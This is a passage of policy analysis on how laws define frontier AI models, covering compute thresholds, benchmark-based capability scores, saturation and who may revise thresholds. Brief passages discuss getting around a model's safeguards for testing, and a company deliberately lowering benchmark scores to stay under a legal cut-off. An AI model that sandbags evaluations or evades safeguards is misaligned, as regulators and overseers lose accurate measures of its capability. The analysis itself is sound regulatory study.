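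The defenders' argument holds for Anthropic. If its largest models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold correctly identifies it as a leading developer, however small its other models are. But SB 53 applies its main duties only to models above that same threshold, whereas the July 2025 draft would have required the company to account for its smaller models too. The argument therefore supports that draft much better than it supports the law California enacted.

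A compute threshold also works only if the most efficient companies keep training very large models. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then need only about a third of the compute for the same result. Both numbers are guesses. If they are right, a developer with those methods could now match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 operations, which is California's limit. A new company could do this without having trained anything larger, and the threshold would not identify it.

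DeepSeek was roughly in that position in early 2025, and the argument fails in its case. By the company's own figures, neither V3 nor R1 reached even half of the EU's compute threshold, so regulators using that threshold would not have singled out DeepSeek for examination. The defenders can still answer that followers arrive later. R1 did, but only four months after OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. That gap is shorter than the nearly eight months the Commission took to decide that iPadOS belonged under the Digital Markets Act.

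In the four months between o1 and R1, officials could have studied o1 and learned which abilities to look for in R1 and which tests to run. They would still have needed the legal power to make a company below the threshold answer their questions, and of the two governments, only the EU has given itself that power.

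## Can capability be measured well enough for a legal test?

To bring a model like R1 into the AI Act's stricter category, officials would have to show that it matched the most advanced models of its day. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a way to do this with a single score. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, leaves open whether the Commission should use this method to classify models under Article 51(1)(a).

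### One score from four benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues look for benchmarks that are public, widely accepted and varied, and that still separate the best models from one another. A benchmark should also be cheap, which they take to mean about $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time. They suggest six. Two of these test whether a model can carry out long tasks with software tools, and the worked example leaves them out. It uses the other four, which the researchers ran on 33 models:

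- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers to each question instead of four
- GPQA Diamond, 198 science questions that can each take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks

They use a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine the results. For example, people's height, weight, arm length and shoe size tend to rise together, so one weighted total, which might be called body size, captures most of the differences between people. Principal component analysis finds the weighting that makes this total vary as much as possible from person to person.

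For AI models, the researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale the columns so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores does not dominate. The method then finds the weighted total that spreads the models out most, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this total as general capability. It accounts for 69 per cent of the variation in the table, so it discards nearly a third of the differences between models. With each benchmark score written as a fraction, the formula is:

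Score = 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH level 5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The four benchmarks have almost equal weight once their scores are on the same scale. GPQA Diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closest together, so each extra point distinguishes a model more from the others. The constant 5.25 sets the average score of the 33 models to zero.

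The formula only ranks models, so a regulator would then have to decide which ones count as "most advanced" by choosing a reference model and using its score as the cut-off. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reach that level, including GPT-4o itself. They add that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice. With o1-preview as the reference, the cut-off would rise to 2.79 and only two of the models would reach it.

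Most models would not need to take every test, because the proposal screens them in stages. A model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro is excluded at the first stage. The second stage requires at least 40 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 45 per cent on MATH level 5. Only models that pass both stages take the remaining tests. These percentages are again illustrative.

Suppose a company has a model with these results:

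| Benchmark | Model's score | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.72 | 2.60 | 1.87 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.48 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| MATH level 5 | 0.52 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| HumanEval | 0.88 | 1.98 | 1.74 |

The model passes both screening stages. Its contributions add up to 6.38, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 1.13, which is above the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that weights the benchmarks equally, which a judge could check with a pocket calculator. On this version the model averages 0.65 against 0.64 for GPT-4o, so the result is the same.

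The method can reverse the result of a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.83 at about a third of the EU's compute threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.52 at nearly four times the threshold. A regulator using the GPT-4o cut-off would include DeepSeek-V3 and leave out Llama 3.1 405B, while the Act's presumption does the opposite.

### What the proposal does not settle

Hobbhahn and colleagues call their example a proof of concept with known faults. They concede that nobody has fully shown what the weighted total means, and that the total depends on which models and benchmarks go into the table. Earlier similar studies found between one and three main factors behind benchmark results. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore advise that any policy using the method should let officials replace the method when a better one appears.

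They also tested the ranking's stability by adding random errors of around 5 percentage points to the scores, which changed the order of roughly 23 of the 528 pairs of models. That is reassuring for a general ranking, but less so for a legal test, which has to classify models close to the threshold. GPT-4o scored 0.99 and Mistral Large 0.94, and three more correct answers from Mistral Large on GPQA Diamond would have closed the gap.

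One of the faults made DeepSeek's R1 look far weaker than it was. The model came 31st out of 33, with 7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, because it kept reaching the limit on output length before it gave an answer. DeepSeek had reported 71.5 per cent on the same benchmark. R1 also scored only 50 per cent on MMLU-Pro, so a regulator who trusted this run would have ruled out one of the world's best models at the first stage of screening.

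### When the benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. Even among the benchmarks less than two years old, about 43 per cent were saturated.

All four benchmarks in the formula have aged quickly. Akhtar and colleagues use HumanEval as their example of rapid saturation. In the Joint Research Centre study, OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 97 per cent on HumanEval and 95 per cent on MATH level 5. Gemini 3 Pro Preview later reached 90.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. On GPQA Diamond, the best of the study's 33 models scored 72 per cent. By September 2026 the top score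 on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was 95.45 per cent, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models because it considered it saturated.

However, whether GPQA Diamond is saturated depends on the definition. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the top three models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, GPQA Diamond does not meet this definition, and a benchmark with a few wrong answers in its key might never meet it. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for such errors.

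Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index:

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models, divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. S approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the uncertainty. On the Vals AI leaderboard the gap is 1.5 points, or three questions, which gives an S of about 0.97, rated "very high". But the index formula counts the test's 198 questions as only about 14, to keep very large benchmarks from distorting comparisons. Counting all 198 would give an S of 0.64, rated "moderate". A law that required officials to replace saturated benchmarks would need to specify which of these definitions applies, and companies would have reason to dispute the choice.

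If a legislature had written the formula and its 0.99 cut-off into a statute in 2025, the statute would soon have covered far too many models. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o ranks 119th of the 138 models that Vals AI lists. SB 1047's dropped performance clause would have had the same problem with its 2024 standard.

Raising the cut-off would help only for a while, because no model can score more than 4.90 on the formula, however capable it is. Near that limit, a few questions with disputed answers could determine which companies have legal duties.

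Harder benchmarks do not necessarily last longer. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on its hardest tier. Claude Fable 5 later scored 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that the original version had mistakes in 43 per cent of its easier problems and 40 per cent of its hardest ones. If a statute had named that version, those mistakes would have been part of the legal test until the legislature amended the statute.

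Keeping test questions private may not solve the problem either. It stops developers from training on the answers, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that regulators might use a private set. But Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Their sample included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence, though it makes sense that a model can become too capable for a test it has never seen. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as were those written by experts.

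Hobbhahn and colleagues expected some of this. They recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the cut-off, the reference model and the testing instructions every six months. A statute could therefore specify the method and leave the choice of benchmarks to a regulator.

### A scale that Epoch AI keeps rebuilding

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids relying on a fixed set of tests. It is the maintained version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built, and it now combines 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

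Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all three together from all the results. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams.

Slopes matter when choosing tests because they affect which models a test can tell apart. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model with a capability of 140 should get 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should get 59 and 72 per cent. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well only near its own difficulty, while WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a much wider range.

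Epoch AI can add a hard new benchmark to its capability scale without discarding the old ones. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. SB 1047's drafters had no such tool, but a law could now use 150 as its cut-off, and that number would keep roughly the same meaning even after every benchmark from 2025 had become too easy to distinguish new models. Officials could also compare a model from 2028 with one from 2024, even if the two had never been tested on the same benchmark.

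The index would still be awkward to use in a statute. Epoch AI recalculates it as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. A company's model could be just below the cut-off in March and just above it in April because a competitor's results changed the estimated difficulty of a benchmark. Every score also has an uncertainty range, except those of the two models whose scores are fixed. If a model's estimated score is 151, with a range of 148 to 154, the law would have to specify which of these numbers counts.

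Coverage is a bigger weakness. Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results to score a model, and an unknown company's model may not have four. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritizes frontier models and that its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. A compute threshold also misses those smaller models, so a regulator would have to test them itself.

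A law would also have to specify whose index it uses. Anthropic has built its own version with private benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Epoch AI, a private organisation, owns the public index and runs it independently, but its *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind funded and helped write the paper behind the index. A rival company whose model met the law's threshold would very likely cite Google DeepMind's involvement in a court challenge.

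*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of each step on a capability scale comes from modelling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not equal a rise from 140 to 150. This is a problem for measuring the speed of progress, but it matters much less for a legal cut-off, which only needs models to be ranked in the right order.

### General ability and dangerous ability

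A model's rank on the Epoch index does not show whether it can help someone build a weapon. The index includes tests of hacking, but it combines them with chess puzzles, creative writing and school mathematics.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, argues that high capability does not always mean high risk and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. It proposes that officials consider both a model's general capability and its results on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harms, when they classify it.

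Capability tests are more developed for some risks than for others. Vanschoren considers those for cybersecurity fairly mature. Several groups are working on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tests for harmful manipulation and for loss of control are at an early stage. One survey lists 144 sets of safety tests, but many cover a narrow topic, and many use questions written by AI models, which can make the tests unreliable.

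Some safety benchmarks measure whether a model *can* do something harmful, such as break into a computer, while others measure whether it *will* produce harmful material when a user asks. AI Luminate, an open set of tests covering 12 kinds of hazard, measures the second, and many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time. But a model may refuse every request and still have dangerous knowledge, or agree to help and know nothing useful. To apply a law based on capability, testers would first need to switch off the model's safeguards or get around them.

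To limit the cost, Vanschoren would begin with cheap tests of general capability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored poorly on the capability tests and showed no warning signs in the quick checks would usually be exempt from the more expensive safety tests, unless their developers intended them for a sensitive field such as medicine. This is practical, but it partly undermines his argument. A model with mediocre general capability that happened to be good at virology could score poorly on the capability tests, pass the quick checks, and never be tested on biology.

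Even a thorough test may not show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's threshold for stricter protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. When it released Claude Opus 4 under those protections in May 2025, it had not shown that the model had this ability, but it could not rule it out as it had for earlier models. The company explained that these judgments take longer as models get closer to the threshold.

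Anthropic could choose caution when it was unsure because it was applying its own policy to its own product. A regulator needs a legal rule for who has the burden of proof. Under the AI Act, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to belong in the stricter category unless its provider shows otherwise, so an unclear result leaves it in that category. The Commission has to justify designating a model below the threshold, so the same result would probably not be enough to include it.

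### Results that depend on the tester

A benchmark score comes too late for duties that apply before training, and it also depends on how the tester runs the model. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI recorded 84 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and 65 per cent with it off. That difference changes the result of the Joint Research Centre formula by 0.63, more than half the distance from an average model to the GPT-4o cut-off.

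A model's classification can also depend on which laboratory's results are used. Hobbhahn and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 405B at 35.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek's technical report gave it 51.1 per cent. Using DeepSeek's figure instead would raise the model's overall score from 0.52 to 1.02, just above the cut-off. That comparison would be unfair because GPT-4o also scores higher in other laboratories' tests, so a law would have to require the same procedure for every model, including the reference model.

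Hobbhahn and colleagues specify a procedure for their four question-and-answer benchmarks. The model reasons before it answers, sees no worked examples, and usually takes each benchmark three times. For tasks that need tools, they list a few basic ones that every model should have. They want to compare models under equal conditions rather than find each model's best possible performance.

But an attacker would look for a model's best performance, which a standard procedure could miss. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the software around a model affects its performance and recommends taking this into account. A law on dangerous capability would need testers to try hard, with good tools and plenty of time, but no one can specify in advance how much effort is enough.

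Developers currently make most of the decisions about how their models are tested. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that they decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that they made these choices. It proposes a public list of such choices that developers would have to report on but could still make freely. Officials could then at least tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a short test.

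A company could also lower its score on purpose. The model in the worked example would drop from 1.13 to 0.97, below the cut-off, if it missed ten more questions on GPQA Diamond. The staged screening makes this easier, since a model that gets 64 per cent on MMLU-Pro never takes the other tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, look for statistical signs of cheating, and rely on whistleblowers. If the regulator got a much better result with the methods a company claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count. The researchers also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would notice them. This deterrent is weaker for a company that is content to look slightly worse than GPT-4o than for one that wants to advertise its model as one of the world's best.

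### Defending a score in court

The EU has announced no designations so far, so its courts have had none to review. A company could challenge one by disputing the answer key, the choice of benchmarks, the weights, the reference model, or the settings that officials used. It could also argue that the model's score was partly due to chance. A score of 48 per cent on a test of 198 questions has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, which is enough to change the formula's result by more than the model's 0.14 lead over the cut-off.

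A regulator could make its decisions easier to defend by designating only models that are clearly above the line. With a margin of 0.25, for example, it would need a score of at least 1.24, so it would not designate the model in the worked example. But some models that do match the reference would stay outside the law.

Public benchmarks make the process fairer, because a company can run the test itself before it releases a model and check the official result afterwards. But the company can also train the model on the questions. A company cannot prepare for a secret benchmark, but it also cannot show that a question was faulty. One compromise would be to publish the method and some sample questions, keep the other questions secret, and let an independent expert examine the secret ones if a company objects. Some secrecy is probably unavoidable for questions about weapons.

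Frequent updates also create a legal problem. If officials change the benchmarks every six months, a company may begin training a model under one test and finish under another. The law would need to set the date that determines which test applies, perhaps the day of release, and give companies reasonable notice of each change.

### Who would run the tests?

Other counts of the EU's evaluation staff differ a little from the 36 that Stan reported. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Commissioner Virkkunen, in a parliamentary reply, put the AI Office's total staff at more than 140, with over 40 in its safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety and compliance units at 71 and reports that the Commission expects about 40 more positions across the two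 during 2027.

A staff of 36 is enough to test general capability. If each benchmark took three days, the limit given by Hobbhahn and colleagues, one person would need 18 days to run all six on a model. Testing fifty models a year would take 900 working days, or about four full-time staff, and the work would go faster once the software was in place.

Dangerous-capability tests need far more people. Vanschoren says they require specialists, such as biologists and security experts, to design the tests and to attack the model themselves, because a fixed set of questions will not reveal every danger. The same small unit has to read companies' safety documents and follow up serious incidents. Hiring is difficult too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies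 could easily earn more than $1 million.

The Commission could hire outside evaluators, but few are qualified to test the most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The article cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Until the EU has about that many, its officials can run general tests on many models but thorough safety tests on only a few. They will have to choose those few before they know which models are dangerous, based on compute, general benchmark scores, or a tip from someone who has seen what a model can do.

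## Who may move the threshold, and in which direction

If lawmakers keep compute as a first filter, somebody has to keep the threshold up to date, and there are reasons to move it in either direction. Developers spend more on training every year, so more models pass a fixed threshold, including many that are far behind the leaders, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so models as capable as the ones that first worried lawmakers end up below the threshold unless it is lowered.

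These two corrections would now give thresholds that differ by a factor of more than 400. The EU adopted its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in June 2024. If the compute of leading models has grown fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, the threshold would have to rise to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026 to stay as close to them as it was. If the compute needed for a given performance has halved every eight months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, the threshold would have to fall to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to cover the same level of capability.

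Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the law is for. If officials want to examine the current leaders, because new dangers are likely to appear there first, the threshold should rise with the leaders' compute. If the law is meant to cover every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because a model does not become safer when another company builds a better one. Society's defences might reduce the threat from a model over time, but no threshold measures those defences.

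### How many models will pass 10^25 and 10^26?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They assumed that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40 per cent of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They also assumed that developers keep dividing their training compute between large and small models as before.

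That last assumption explains why the count speeds up. In the past data, each tenfold band of training compute received roughly ten times as much total compute as the band below it. Each model in the higher band also took about ten times as much compute to train, so the number of models per band stayed about the same. There is one such band above the EU threshold when the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP. Once the largest run reaches 10^27, there are two, and about twice as many new models pass the threshold each year.

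The AI Act may cover more or fewer models than the forecast includes. Some models in the forecast will never reach the EU market, and image and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose. But the database leaves out less prominent models, and the forecast does not account for companies that modify other developers' models.

The number of models above 10^26 operations would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to reach the median forecast. The analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment said there were still only a few in October 2025. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations also suggests that the forecast may be too high, since the forecast is based on the assumption that developers put their growing supply of compute into ever larger released models. One company's models are not enough evidence to be sure, and developers publish too little for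 outsiders to make a reliable count.

### A threshold tied to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this threshold from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around a number that steady. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), an article from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, supports the general idea. A relative threshold would suit the AI Act in particular, because the Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

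However, a relative threshold would be awkward for developers. Suppose the largest run so far took 10^27 operations, which is one outside estimate for Anthropic's Mythos. The threshold would then be a tenth of that, 10^26, the same as California's. If a competitor then completed a run of 8 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 8 × 10^26, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, though it had not changed. This would happen even if the competitor's model was disappointing. Developers also keep their totals secret, so a company could not work out whether its next model would be covered.

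A regulator could solve part of this by collecting compute totals in confidence and publishing a threshold each January for training runs that start that year. Models that were already covered could stay covered, at least for duties such as protecting their parameters against theft. But the threshold would still rise as the leading developers used more compute, so it would miss developers that later reach a dangerous capability with less.

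### Who can change the number?

The European Commission has the widest power now in force. Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, in the Commission's consolidated text, it must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect "the state of the art". It does so through a delegated act, which it adopts itself. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the act within three months, or six if either extends the deadline. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and can add benchmarks and other indicators, so it does not have to rely on compute alone.

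The article gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that might justify a change. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models pass the threshold, which favours raising it. Algorithmic improvements let a model match the most capable models with less compute, which favours lowering it. But the most capable models also benefit from better algorithms, so a threshold meant to reflect the state of the art should fall only if those models need less compute. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

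The US Commerce Secretary could have acted faster under the 2023 executive order, which let the secretary raise or lower the reporting threshold after consulting other senior officials, without a vote in Congress. But because the power came from a president's order, the next president could revoke it alone, and President Trump did so before the department had finished its first rule.

*SB 1047* would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. An earlier version gave this power to a proposed Frontier Model Division, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Neither the agency nor the division could have changed the $100 million cost test, so the power would mostly have been useful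 for narrowing the law.

Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the threshold. An earlier version of the bill allowed the attorney general to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the September 2025 amendments that answered opponents' concerns. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations every year. This leaves elected politicians to decide who has legal duties, but it is slow. If the department recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, if the compute needed to match a given model falls at Epoch AI's central rate, a developer could match a model that needed 10^26 operations in September 2025 with about a tenth of the compute.

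The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, uses the same 10^26 definition as California. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could "by regulation increase" the threshold but could not lower it.

This limit could prevent the under secretary from following the bill's own instructions. The under secretary must aim for a threshold that covers only the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are the main reason to think that 10^26 is, or will become, too high. But if the under secretary concluded that dangerous models were appearing at 3 × 10^25, the bill would not allow the threshold to be lowered to cover them. The bill requires a review at least every two years, but only of whether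 an increase is warranted.

The limit makes it easier for companies to plan, because an official cannot suddenly impose duties on them. Congress may also reasonably want to decide for itself when to regulate more companies, and it could still lower the threshold with a new law. But the bill's sponsors could have protected small companies in a less restrictive way, since most of the bill's duties already depend on a developer's revenue and spending.

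| Instrument | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up or down | Parliament or Council can block the change |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Commerce Secretary | Up or down | Consultation with other officials |
| California SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency | Up or down, but the cost test stays | Approval by the Board of Frontier Models |
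| California SB 53 | State legislature | Up or down | Governor's signature |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Public comment, and 180 days' notice |

### California's first review

The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's page for tracking these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed. On its own page about the review, the department asks for comments on the three definitions but gives no draft or preferred number.

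Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents the yearly review as an answer to "scope creep", in which the law covers more and more developers as computing improves. That was a natural worry in 2025, but the more pressing problem now may be that the law misses frontier models. If some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, the current definition no longer follows the frontier as the statute intends, and the obvious correction is to lower the threshold. A lower threshold would cover more developers, but those with annual revenue of $500 million or less would still have only the lighter duties.

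The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow, according to Public.Law's copy of the statute, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. This requirement applies only to the department's recommendations, so a new federal definition would not change California law automatically. Because of the exception for SB 53's purposes, the department could reject a federal definition so narrow that it left out the developers the law was meant to cover.

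The department has little to align its definition with at present because the 2023 order has been revoked. The order of June 2026 defines a "covered frontier model", but an executive order arguably doesn't count as a law or regulation in this sense. Its threshold is also classified, which would suit California badly because the department must favour definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can check.

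California may soon impose much heavier duties on whichever developers its definition covers. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training and after release, and a power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also be able to cap AI systems' work on designing their own successors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement describes baseline standards for "all AI developers" and doesn't mention a compute threshold or a minimum size. If the legislature does limit these duties to frontier models, a badly set threshold will matter far more than it does under SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish documents.

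### Federal bills and state definitions

Congress could also make California's choice irrelevant by pre-empting state law, or barring states from regulating the same subject. In June 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also defined frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it added a revenue test for frontier developers that the state laws lack, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

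The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause covers fewer subjects but has no end date. States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as targets, so the clause appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new". States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

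The clause applies to far more companies than the bill's own duties do, because it protects any organization that builds or trains an AI model, even one trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model that is dangerously good at biology. The federal law would not require the company to report on the model's risks, and no state could require it either. Since the under secretary could not lower the threshold, only Congress could close this gap.

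One provision of the U.S. House of Representatives bill does cover smaller models. If the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order against a frontier model, the order also applies to later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. But the order mainly binds the original developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, so an unrelated start-up that trained its own model on those outputs might not be bound by it.

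The bill's size tests also differ from California's. To count as a large frontier developer, a company would need revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years. A new laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would still be exempt from the main duties, as it is under SB 53. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, but its sponsors could reintroduce it.

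### A European proposal for 10^26 and an American one for 10^25

Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and have officials review it twice a year. They recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability, which gets harder every year as algorithms improve.

In April 2025, about 30 models were above 10^25 and only two were above 10^26, so a threshold that met the target of 10 to 20 models would have been somewhere between those two round numbers. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 now would remove the presumption from most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The Commission would spend less time on companies' arguments for exempting outdated models, but it would have to designate each advanced model below 10^26 individually.

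*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposes US rules that use the EU's present figure of 10^25 training FLOP. The rules would apply to developers of models above that figure that also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less compute.

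The proposal would fix two problems with SB 53. Its spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover every model they offer to customers, regardless of how much compute it took, and any substantially riskier model they use internally. SB 53 had a similar requirement before the legislature cut smaller models from the bill. However, V3 and R1 would not have brought DeepSeek under the proposal, because both took less than half of 10^25 FLOP.

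The two proposals conflict less than their numbers suggest. Erben and colleagues want a short list of models for a regulator to examine, while Anthropic wants to regulate a short list of companies and relies on financial tests to keep it short. Anthropic had earlier considered using only financial tests. Its *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave as examples annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion.

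In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the compute threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

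If the bill keeps the framework's money tests, few start-ups would qualify. But Sacks has a point about established software companies. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024, and if prices keep falling at the rate they cite, it would be under $2 million by 2028. Any company with $500 million of AI revenue could easily spend that on its own model, so the compute test would exclude hardly any companies that met the revenue test. The agency could fix this in its annual review if it had the power to raise the compute threshold and used it.

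Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The proposed definition is weak evidence for this charge because it would cover more of Anthropic's own models than a threshold of 10^26 would, and it would exempt small competitors.

Other parts of the draft support the suspicion more strongly. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The developer could pay its own evaluators, who would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the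 lowest price.

The draft would also pre-empt state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should pre-empt such rules only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Safety advocates argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic called the pre-emption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.
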